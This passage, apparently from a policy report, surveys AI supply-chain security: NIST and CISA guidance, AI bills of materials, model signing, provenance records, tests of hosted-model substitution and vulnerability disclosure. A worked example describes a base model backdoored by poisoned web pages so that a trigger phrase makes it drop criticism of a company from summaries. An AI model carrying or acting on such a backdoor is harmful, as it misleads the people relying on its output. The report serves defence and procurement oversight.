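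The other project is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) starts from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security program should achieve. It gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in three areas: securing AI systems, including their supply chains; using AI for defence; and resisting attacks that use AI. For many governance outcomes, the draft's only advice on securing AI is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which fits CISA's view that AI is a type of software. The draft is preliminary, and at least one more public draft will follow. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gave its status in mid-November 2026 as "Reviewing Comments".

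| Document | Main user | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF 1.1 | Software developers | General secure development | Final, February 2022 |
| SP 800-218A | Developers of generative AI and large models | Adds weights, training data and acquired models | Final, July 2024 |
| SSDF 1.2 | Software developers | Adds continuous improvement and safer updates | Draft, as of April 2026 |
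| Control overlays | Organisations that use or develop AI | Select and adapt specific controls | Concept paper and one outline, as of December 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Managers of security programs | Sets priorities | Preliminary draft, as of November 2026 |

The last two projects take their new names from the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to NIST, agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", but documents already issued stay unchanged. SP 800-218A therefore still uses "AI", while the overlays will use "SI". Dempsey and Grotto worried that naming AI in one rule might seem to exclude it from another, and having two names for the same technology makes that misreading easier. A contract that cites both documents should define the terms as equivalent.

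### Guidance on data from the NSA and CISA

In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. Much of it covers how to protect data an organisation already holds, for example by encrypting it, controlling access to it and deleting it safely.

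In the part on the data supply chain, the agencies advise buyers to consider requiring anyone who provides a dataset or base model to formally certify that it is free from known compromised data. They also expect the developer of a base model to be able to give assurances about its data sources. This guidance is stricter for suppliers than SP 800-218A, which makes disclosing the origin of training data optional, but both documents are voluntary.

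Because such a certificate includes the word "known", a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. An agency would learn more by also asking for the list of sources and the results of the supplier's checks, and by requiring the supplier to report any of those sources later found to have been poisoned.

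## Bills of materials that list models and datasets

When one of a model's data sources is found to be poisoned, an agency has to find every product the source affected. An SBOM makes that kind of search possible for ordinary software. Several groups have worked out what an AI BOM, which also lists models and datasets, should contain, but much of the information needed to fill one in is missing for most public models.

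### How an SBOM works

The original list of an SBOM's minimum contents, the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), has seven fields for each component:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who created the component |
| Component name | What the supplier calls it |
| Version | Which release it is |
| Other unique identifiers | Codes for looking it up in databases |
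| Dependency relationship | Which larger piece of software includes it |
| Author of SBOM data | Who wrote the entry |
| Timestamp | When they wrote it |

The dependency relationships connect the components into a tree. A chatbot may include the LiteLLM gateway, which includes other libraries, which include others. Someone who learns of a flaw in one of the lowest libraries can follow the links up to the chatbot. To meet the 2021 minimum, a supplier had to list at least the top level of the tree and mark its "known unknowns", the places where it did not know whether there were further components. Without those marks, a customer might conclude that a component was absent when the supplier had not looked for it.

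A notice disclosing a flaw normally gives the component's name and the affected versions, often as a standard identifier that software can read. A tool then searches an agency's SBOMs for those versions. An agency could have found the compromised copies of LiteLLM this way.

A match does not always mean the product is vulnerable, because the product may never run the flawed part of the component. The supplier can investigate and publish its conclusion in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a format that customers' tools can read. The US Department of Commerce cited vendor data suggesting that only a fairly small share of vulnerable components cause a security problem where customers use them, so VEX could prevent much needless work.

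In August 2025, CISA released a draft update, the *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, for comment. In its announcement, CISA (2025) listed the additions as each component's hash and licence, the name of the tool that generated the SBOM, and the "generation context", meaning the stage of development at which the supplier generated it. CISA and 17 other organisations published the final version, the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July 2026. It has 17 fields, ten of them new.

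The final version also changes two practices that matter for AI. Suppliers should now list components at every level of the tree. For each missing item, they should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it, and a buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential data. An AI developer could therefore no longer use the same label for a data source it never traced and one it prefers to keep secret. All of this is guidance, and agencies are not required to ask for SBOMs.

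### Where models and datasets fit badly

CISA applies the 2026 minimum to AI software but adds no fields for it. The existing fields work well for the ordinary code in an AI system, such as the runtime library, but less well for models and datasets. This is partly because CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate.

A dataset is not a dependency under CISA's definition, because a model needs it only during training. A base model is a dependency of an adapter, which modifies it and cannot run without it. But if a developer fine-tunes all the weights of a base model, the result is a complete new file that runs without the original. A supplier could therefore satisfy the definition and still omit the dataset and the base model, the entries an agency would need after a poisoning. The 2021 text mentioned an optional "derivation" relationship for a component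 adapted from another, which describes a fine-tuned model much better.

Other parts of the 2026 text are also written as if components were code. The text allows an SBOM to exclude non-code files, and a safetensors file of weights could count as one. The hash field is for an "executable" file. CISA clearly means to include AI, since it names AI systems among the possible components, but a supplier that left out its model weights could cite this wording in its defence.

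VEX statements are also harder to support for a model, because no source code determines its behaviour. An engineer can check whether a product calls the flawed function in a library. The supplier of a model fine-tuned from a poisoned base would have to test it for the backdoor before declaring it "not affected", and might miss the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

CISA wants suppliers to issue a new SBOM with every release, but this is hard to apply to a hosted model that its provider updates often and without notice. CISA concedes that frequent SBOMs for cloud software could overwhelm both sides and leaves the details for later work. The customer also has no model file to hash, so it cannot check the provider's SBOM entry. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked cloud providers only to confirm that they kept an SBOM internally and could act on it.

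Some AI systems also change what they depend on while they run. An agent may search the web, call an outside tool or start another agent that exists for only a few seconds. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) accept that an AI BOM can record what a system is made of but not its state at a given moment. An agency would need logs to record that state.

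### Proposed fields for AI

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the most detailed official proposal. CISA and the other G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies wrote it together, building on *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It lists 50 elements that suppliers would provide in addition to an ordinary SBOM. They cover the record itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

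For each model, the supplier would give the name, identifier, version, producer, licence, hash, architecture and training methods. For each dataset, it would describe the contents, where they came from, how the developer collected and processed them, and whether they include personal or other sensitive information. The group considered but left out a system's degree of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromise could do.

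The G7 text lets a supplier record that one component is "largely derived from" another, which would connect a fine-tuned model to its base. CISA's own list, published two months later, has no such relationship. Even the G7 text has no separate field for the base model and includes a model's ancestry in the general description, along with its capabilities and limitations. If suppliers write this as free text, a tool searching for a poisoned base model could easily miss it.

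Friedman and Leiserson have broader objections. Friedman led the government's SBOM work at NTIA and later CISA, so he has a stake in how others extend it, but the criticisms are reasonable. The G7 elements are "not mandatory", so they do not set a minimum that a buyer could insist on. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could describe the same product differently. The agencies also wrote the list without the wide public participation that had helped SBOMs gain industry acceptance.

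The memo proposes 21 fields as a starting point, 12 for datasets and nine for models, with an ancestry field in each group. It also distinguishes between the organisation that created a model and the supplier that provided it to the buyer, which often differ on a hub full of copies. The memo acknowledges that some fields are hard to fill in. A dataset may have no clear country of origin if its data came from websites around the world, and a developer that acquired a dataset may not know how earlier owners filtered it.

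These lists specify what to record, but software also needs a standard format for encoding it. The two dominant formats, both of which now cover AI, are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is more popular for tracking licences and origins, while CycloneDX, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, is more popular for managing vulnerabilities.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a volunteer group extended SPDX. The group started in 2021, considered 103 fields and made few of them compulsory so that more developers would adopt the format. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile for data. The AI profile includes a model's type, training, limitations and safety risks. The Dataset profile includes how the developer collected and cleaned the data and any known biases.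 The group decided to wait until version 3.1 to add fields for a system's configuration and deployment.

CycloneDX treats a model as another type of component. According to *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for a tool that scores bills of materials, the model's entry has the type "machine-learning-model" and an attached model card, which can include how the developer trained the model. Each training dataset is a separate component of type "data".

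| Proposal | Purpose | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Voluntary list of contents | 13 elements, including producer, hash and training methods | 10 elements, including hash, provenance and sensitivity |
| Friedman and Leiserson | Shorter list for discussion | 9 fields, including supplier, original creator and ancestry | 12 fields, including supplier, origin and ancestry |
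| SPDX 3.0 | Data format | AI profile with 20 fields, 5 of them compulsory | Dataset profile with 18 fields, 6 of them compulsory |
| CycloneDX | Data format | Component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card | Component of type "data" |

The SPDX fields seem to be broad enough. Rajbahadur and colleagues took 46 requirements from eight studies of how organisations would use an AI BOM and found that the format could represent all of them. The fields also covered every question in a large software company's internal ethics and legal checklists. But members of the group that designed the format did much of this checking, and it shows only that suppliers have somewhere to put the information. The software company could automatically fill in only 40% of the fields for models it had obtained from others.

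### An AI BOM for a document summariser

Suppose an agency buys a tool that summarises long documents. The contractor started with a free base model, trained an adapter on the agency's own memos, and used an open-source library to run the two together. When the agency's machines are busy, the tool sends documents to a hosted model instead. In plain form, its AI BOM might look like this, with hypothetical names and numbers:

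| Component | Version | Producer | Hash | Relationship | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 2.1 | Contractor | 7c19… | Finished product | None |
| Alder (base model) | 1.0 | Research lab | e03b… | Part of the summariser | Origin of some web data unknown |
| Memos with summaries | March 2026 | Agency | 51fa… | Training data for the adapter | None |
| Adapter | 1.4 | Contractor | b288… | Part of the summariser; derived from Alder and the memos | None |
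| Runtime library | 0.9.2 | Open-source project | 90de… | Runs Alder and the adapter | None |
| Brook (hosted model) | Not stated | Cloud provider | Unknown | Fallback when the agency's machines are busy | Base model and training data withheld |

Researchers then report that Alder 1.0 has a backdoor, which someone planted by poisoning web pages. When a document contains a certain phrase, the model leaves criticism of a particular company out of its summary. The agency searches its AI BOMs for Alder 1.0 and finds the summariser within minutes. It compares the hash in the researchers' report with the one in its own record. A match confirms that the agency has the backdoored file and not, say, a corrected one that the lab released under the same name. The search also finds any other product that its supplier recorded as derived from Alder.

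Next the agency needs to know whether the backdoor works in the summariser. Training the adapter may not have removed it, so the contractor has to test the base model and adapter together. If the researchers published the trigger phrase, the contractor can insert it into sample documents and check whether criticism disappears from the summaries. If they did not, the agency should assume the product is affected.

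Sending every document to Brook may not be a safe stopgap, because Brook's provider has withheld the name of its base model, which could be Alder 1.0. The agency has to ask the provider which model it is. Until it gets an answer, the safest course is for staff to read the documents themselves, which is slow but avoids the risk of replacing one poisoned model with another.

To fix the problem permanently, the contractor needs a different base model. The adapter consists of adjustments to Alder's weights, so it probably won't work with another model, and the contractor will have to train a new adapter. The contractor can still use the memos, and can check their hash to confirm that nobody has changed them. The contractor then releases a new version of the summariser with a new AI BOM.

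The AI BOM cannot show which past summaries the backdoor distorted. To identify them, the agency would need logs of which documents the tool processed and which model handled each one. If staff had reused the summaries to train another system, that system's AI BOM should list the summariser as a data source.

The search would be much harder if the researchers could identify only the poisoned web pages and not the models trained on them. The lab does not know where some of Alder's data came from, so the agency could not tell whether Alder had trained on those pages. If a flawed component is not listed in an ordinary SBOM, customers can often conclude that they are safe from the flaw. They can rarely conclude this from a list of training data, because few developers of large models know all their data sources.

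### How complete the records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest study of these records, used an OWASP tool to generate AI BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects whatever the publisher has put on the model's page, arranges it in CycloneDX format and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

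| Information | Share of AI BOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score makes the records look better than they are. Every record earned all 20 of the 100 points that are for basic format fields, such as a serial number, because the tool fills those in itself. The records averaged 19.5% on the fields that describe the model in detail.

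The tool may also be responsible for some of the gaps. None of the records stated an intended use, although at least some publishers had almost certainly written one. Several of the always-empty fields have names that match SPDX's, but the tool writes CycloneDX, so it may have had no working way to fill them. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appeared. The figures for licences and datasets are probably more reliable, since Hugging Face has standard labels for both.

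About 60% of the records listed no dataset, so a search for a poisoned dataset would miss those models. Records listed a dataset for 65% of models with a linked research paper, compared with 35% of the rest. This may be because researchers are used to describing their data, while publishers under commercial pressure may not bother. An engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually put off documentation and that this later caused "a lot of pain".

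A high score does not show that a model is trustworthy. The 269 records with the top score were largely for models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were for compressed or republished versions. Anyone who republishes a famous model can copy its documentation, so the record may be fairly complete even if that person has altered the weights. Proving that the file is authentic requires other evidence, such as a signature.

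The study also measured only whether information was present, not whether it was true. A publisher that named the wrong dataset, or only one of the ten it used, would get the same credit as one that named them all correctly. There seem to be no figures on accuracy at a comparable scale. Checking an entry would usually require the developer's training records, which outsiders rarely have.

All of these models are also public. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the developers of many of the largest commercial models treat the models' training data and ancestry as trade secrets. The gaps are therefore likely to be worse for the hosted models that agencies use most, and better tools will not fill them.

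### The Army's plan and the dispute over disclosure

The US Army tested whether suppliers would disclose this information and soon backed down. In August 2023, Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, sought industry's views on a possible AI BOM. He said the Army wanted to reduce the ways an attacker could reach its algorithms and was not interested in suppliers' intellectual property, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023). That December, the Army formally asked companies to comment on a version for Project Linchpin, its program for developing and testing AI in a secure environment.

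In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits proposed that suppliers provide an SBOM of the software used to build and check each model. Suppliers would also describe the model's architecture, training data, hyperparameters and intended use, and trace where the data came from.

Companies worried that this would give away too much. In *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*, the law firm Wiley considered it reasonable for them to fear that the customer could reverse-engineer their algorithms or that a competitor could obtain them. Bang partly agreed. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quoted him as saying that, depending on what the Army requested, it could have "the ingredients" to reconstruct a supplier's algorithm.

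On 22 April 2024 Bang announced that the Army would ask for a much shorter summary card instead. Breaking Defense reported that he compared it to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm". By September the Army was nonetheless preparing to require SBOMs for new software, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024), but it had not adopted a formal policy on AI BOMs.

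The Army had asked for more than it needed to trace a compromised component. A model's architecture and hyperparameters could help a competitor copy it but would not help an agency find the products built on Alder. Friedman and Leiserson's list omits both. The Army could have asked only for the name, version and hash of each model and dataset, and for the base model behind each fine-tuned model. That request would have met much of the security need and been harder to refuse.

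It would not have satisfied everyone, because for some suppliers the choice of data or base model is itself the secret. Hashes can help a little. If researchers publish the hash of a poisoned dataset, a buyer can check whether its supplier used that exact file, without learning what else the supplier used. But developers usually filter and combine datasets before training, which changes the hash, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the supplier did not use the poisoned data.

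Another argument against disclosure is that it could help attackers. Dempsey and Grotto worried in 2021 that naming the dataset behind a model could help attackers decide what to poison. Similarly, an attacker who saw the summariser's AI BOM could download Alder and practise on it until they found inputs that also fooled the summariser. If an agency collected hundreds of AI BOMs in one place, an attacker who obtained them could use them to find the agency's weak points.

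This is a good reason to limit who can see the records, but not to stop keeping them. Secrecy would not protect the agency from someone who poisons a popular dataset and waits to see which products use it. The SolarWinds intruders worked in a similar way, choosing their victims after customers had installed the tainted updates. CISA's guidance allows suppliers to restrict access to an SBOM, as long as authorised customers can load it into their security tools.

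Friedman and Leiserson suggest a compromise until buyers and suppliers agree on a standard AI BOM. Contracts would require suppliers to keep an inventory of their software, models, datasets, tools and services and to use it to answer questions about new risks, but suppliers would not have to hand it over. The payment-card industry similarly requires companies to keep an inventory of the software components they use. In the summariser case, Brook's provider could say whether its model derives from Alder without revealing anything else about the model.

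The drawback is that the agency has to take the supplier's word. The memo notes that laws against false claims would deter some dishonesty if the contract were clear enough, and that outside certifiers could check the inventory. It also describes the arrangement as a step towards a full AI BOM, which would let customers hold the data themselves instead of waiting for each supplier to reply. An agency that accepted the compromise should at least set a deadline for answers, since it could not safely use Brook until the provider responded.

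## Signatures and provenance records for models

An agency has few ways to check what Brook's provider tells it about the model, but it can check more about Alder because it holds the files. Digital signatures let a buyer confirm who released a model and that nobody has changed it since. Signed provenance records could also let the buyer check how the developer made the model, but the tools for them are at an early stage.

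### How model signing works

An attacker who can replace a model on a download site can often replace the hash listed next to it too. A signature prevents this by tying the hash to an identity that the attacker doesn't control. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the main standard for models. It comes from an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and works with ordinary signing keys or with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the process has five steps:

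1. The producer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers every file. The signature is a separate file, and the model itself stays unchanged.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
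5. Before loading the model, the buyer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected producer.

Checking the signer's identity matters because an attacker can validly sign a tampered model with their own key. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signer's identity is a particular IBM email address.

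With Sigstore, a model's producer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires, so it does not have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that an insider or intruder who signs a tampered model in the producer's name leaves an entry in a public log that can expose them. This helps only if the producer monitors the log.

Some publishers sign only a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the unsigned templates and configuration files released with the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents that attack.

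### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on that version shows that NVIDIA released the files, but does not show that Meta did.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat signs the packaged models in its own registry. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it. Automatic signing is probably the best way to reach small publishers, who are unlikely to learn a new tool. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the October release of the open-source signing software, was still labelled "alpha".

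Buyers seem further behind than producers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that can do it automatically, but an administrator has to install it and choose which programs it covers.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed the manifest, and that the buyer's files match the ones listed there. Checking the signature would expose a model that someone swapped on a hub, including one uploaded under a re-registered account name.

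A valid signature does not prove that the model is safe, accurate or honestly described. If Alder's lab had trained on the poisoned web pages and then signed the result, every copy would contain the backdoor and still pass the check. Google (2025), which helped develop model signing, acknowledges that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the systems used for training.

The signature may also not cover the file that people run. Many users download a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, often by someone other than the original developer. The rounding changes every hash. The person who quantized the model can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, a buyer has to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

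Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found that none recorded enough detail for buyers to do this. They then tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four of the repositories. After they worked out two settings that the publishers had omitted, seven matched exactly. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. An agency could also avoid it by having its contractor quantize the signed original.

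### Build provenance and training runs

For ordinary software, a provenance record describes how a build system turned source code into a finished file. Developers often write it as an in-toto statement, a standard format that names a file, gives its hash and attaches a claim about it. ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that a model's signature, build record and bill of materials can all be in-toto statements about the same file.

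How far a buyer can trust a build record depends on who wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF standard, has three build levels that address this. Its authors designed them for software, but they translate to training fairly naturally:

| Level | Requirement for software | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of the build | The developer lists the data, code and settings it used |
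| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | The training platform writes the record, so researchers do not fill it in by hand |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The training code cannot forge the record or interfere with other runs |

A useful training record would need at least four kinds of information:

- **Data:** a hash of the exact dataset after filtering, and the order in which the model saw it.
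- **Code:** the versions of the training program and every library it used.
- **Settings:** the hyperparameters, the random seeds and the hash of any base model.
- **Hardware:** the type and number of chips, and their driver software.

The base model's hash would let a buyer trace a fine-tuned model's record to the record for its base, and so on back to the original model. After a dataset was poisoned, an agency could search these records for the dataset's hash. It could trust the results more than an AI BOM that the supplier filled in by hand.

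Large training runs would be awkward to record, however, because they can last for months, restart from saved copies, and change settings along the way. The record would have to cover each stretch. Many large developers also run their own training platforms, so a signature from the platform also comes from the supplier, which weakens the separation that gives level 2 its value. A cloud company that rented out the hardware could sign more independently.

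OpenSSF's signing library does not yet produce provenance records. *signing ml artifacts*, a document from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists them as planned for future releases and suggests that buyers could then automatically reject models trained on untrusted data. A draft standard by one person, Sharif, would link signed records from the training data through to each output.

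### Why a buyer can rarely rerun the training

Reproducible builds are common in some ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when testers built them twice under different conditions.

Most buyers could not afford to retrain a large model. Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 GPUs each to train Llama 3. A buyer would also need the training data, which the developer may be keeping secret or may no longer be allowed to share.

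A buyer who had the money and data to retrain a model would probably still get different weights. Developers shuffle the training examples, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) treats the outcome of training as random partly for this reason. Recording the random seed makes the order of the examples repeatable, but the arithmetic can still vary. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow over a long run. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting could change the output of quantization, a far shorter calculation than training.

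An auditor could rerun a short stretch of training and accept small differences in the result, but an attacker could hide changes within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai tried a statistical test that allowed for harmless rounding differences in quantized files, and it missed a targeted edit to the weights.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a supplier has no records, or an agency doubts the ones it has, researchers can test the model itself for signs that it derives from another model. Such a test could help the agency find out whether Brook derives from Alder.

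*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model descends from another model. The test sends random prompts to both models and counts how often they choose the same next token, then compares the suspect model with several unrelated models in the same way. It flags the pair as related only if the two models agree significantly more often than the suspect model agrees with any of the unrelated ones. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were truly related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs.

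Results on a more recent benchmark are much weaker. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model derives from another by swapping a few letters in each prompt and comparing how the two models' answers change. The benchmark covered 149 models and variants, some of them fine-tuned, quantized or run with different settings. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated models, the method identified 40% of the derived ones. This was the best result among the compared methods that need neither the weights nor training on labelled examples. REEF, which examines a model's internal activity, identified 63%.

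Those rates would make the SetPrint method hard to use across the government. Suppose agencies had 1,000 AI products, of which 20 derived from Alder. The method would find about eight of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten other products. A match is a good reason to question the supplier, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a product doesn't derive from Alder. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, but a supplier hiding its base model may do so.

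Access to the weights makes it much easier to tell whether two models are related. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, calculate the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare how it varies across layers in two models. Across more than 110 pairs, models with a common base scored highest for similarity, followed by different sizes from the same series, then unrelated models. Older methods had trouble separating the last two groups but could already recognise models with a common base, which is what an agency would need to know after a backdoor report.

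### What a customer of a hosted model can verify

A customer of a hosted model cannot check a signature without the model's files. If the weights are public, the customer can run its own copy and compare that copy's answers with the hosted model's.

It is hard for customers to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its words worked better, but many providers don't disclose these. A dishonest provider may also recognise the test questions and use the right model only for those.

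*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, using only the text of about 200 answers, which cost less than 16 cents to collect. The auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is, adjusts for the provider's likely settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and the test never detected it, but it detected that release 69% of the time when another company served it.

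Customers of a closed model have no copy of the model for comparison. They can repeat their own test questions and notice when the answers change, but they cannot establish which model produced the answers.

Attested hardware is the most practical proposal for closing this gap. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and a remote customer checks the signature against the chip maker's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPUs that run the model.

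The basic measurement misses the weights, which load after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on such hardware, computes a single hash for all the weights and includes it in the start-up settings that the hardware measures. The operating system then refuses to read any data that doesn't match. Anyone can compute the same hash from an open-weight model's public files, but customers of a private model can confirm only that it has not changed. An agency could still detect a silent replacement and rerun its acceptance tests whenever the hash changed.

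*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes testing models with private weights inside protected hardware. An auditing program runs the tests and publishes a certificate with the results and the model's hash. Customers can then check that the model serving them is the one that was tested. The results depend on the quality of the tests, which could still miss a backdoor.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. However, the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and the security of its hardware.

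Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for that trust. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a prototype in which the provider proves that an answer came from a model it had committed to, without revealing the weights. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass verification. Agencies are unlikely to be able to use this for large models soon.

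### Federal guidance on integrity checks

Several federal documents recommend integrity checks for models. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA and the FBI co-wrote, advises organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of each part of an AI system with signatures and checksums, and to inspect imported models in an isolated environment before use. But the guidance excludes organisations that use AI systems run by someone else, so it does not help an agency that uses a hosted model. SP 800-218A recommends that developers verify the models they acquire.

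In March 2026, the NSA co-signed NCSC-NZ's international guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It recommends hashes and signatures for data, but warns that these cannot reveal changes made to the data before it was published.

All three documents are advisory. The closest thing to a requirement is in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Control SI-7, which is in the standard set for moderate- and high-impact systems, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. For high-impact systems, the set also includes cryptographic checks on selected software before installation. Neither control mentions model weights, and each agency decides which files to cover. An agency could therefore require its staff to verify model files without waiting for a new rule.

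## Numbering, disclosing and fixing AI vulnerabilities

Signatures and provenance records help an agency establish which model it has installed, but they are less useful when somebody later finds a weakness in that model. For ordinary software, the government has a well-developed process that gives a flaw a public number and gives agencies a deadline for fixing it. This process works for bugs in AI software without adaptation. A weakness in a model's learned behaviour can enter the same process, but it will often drop out before anyone has a firm deadline.

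### From a report to a deadline

For a civilian agency, the process normally runs as follows:

1. Someone reports the flaw to the vendor, the agency or a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).
2. An organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers assigns one to the flaw.
3. An analyst rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
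4. NIST enters the flaw in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).
5. If attackers are using the flaw, CISA adds it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.
6. Agencies fix the flaw by a deadline that CISA sets.

Most vulnerability management depends on each flaw having an identifier. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that NIST requires one for every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A commercial scanner that detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server looks up the identifiers recorded for that version and prompts the agency to upgrade, so a flaw without an identifier produces no alert.

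MITRE, a nonprofit, leads the CVE program but leaves much of the numbering to other organisations. There were about 120 of these in 2020, and they had wide discretion. Under the 2020 rules, if a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, the program had to treat it as one. If the owner didn't, the numbering organisation could still do so on the grounds that the problem violated the product's security policy or caused harm. These rules were looser than the definition that Cattell and colleagues criticised in 2024, and they could cover flaws in AI models.

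### How agencies receive reports

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to civilian agencies. They don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. Dempsey and Grotto wanted the government to apply one of them, *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* from September 2020, expressly to AI. It gave each agency 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and two years to extend that policy to every internet-accessible system.

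An agency's policy must state which systems outsiders may test, what kinds of tests they may run and where to send a report. The agency must accept anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the policy. It may ask a researcher to delay publication, but CISA considers a delay of more than 90 days hard to justify. The agency must also tell CISA immediately about credible reports of new flaws in commercial products that are likely to affect other organisations.

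CISA set no deadline for fixing reported vulnerabilities. Each agency sets its own targets for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, and sends CISA quarterly figures on how long these steps take. CISA allowed this flexibility partly because many reported flaws have no CVE identifier or severity rating, and a patch may not be the right remedy. The approach suits AI fairly well, because an agency can accept a report about a model's behaviour without first deciding whether the behaviour should get a CVE identifier.

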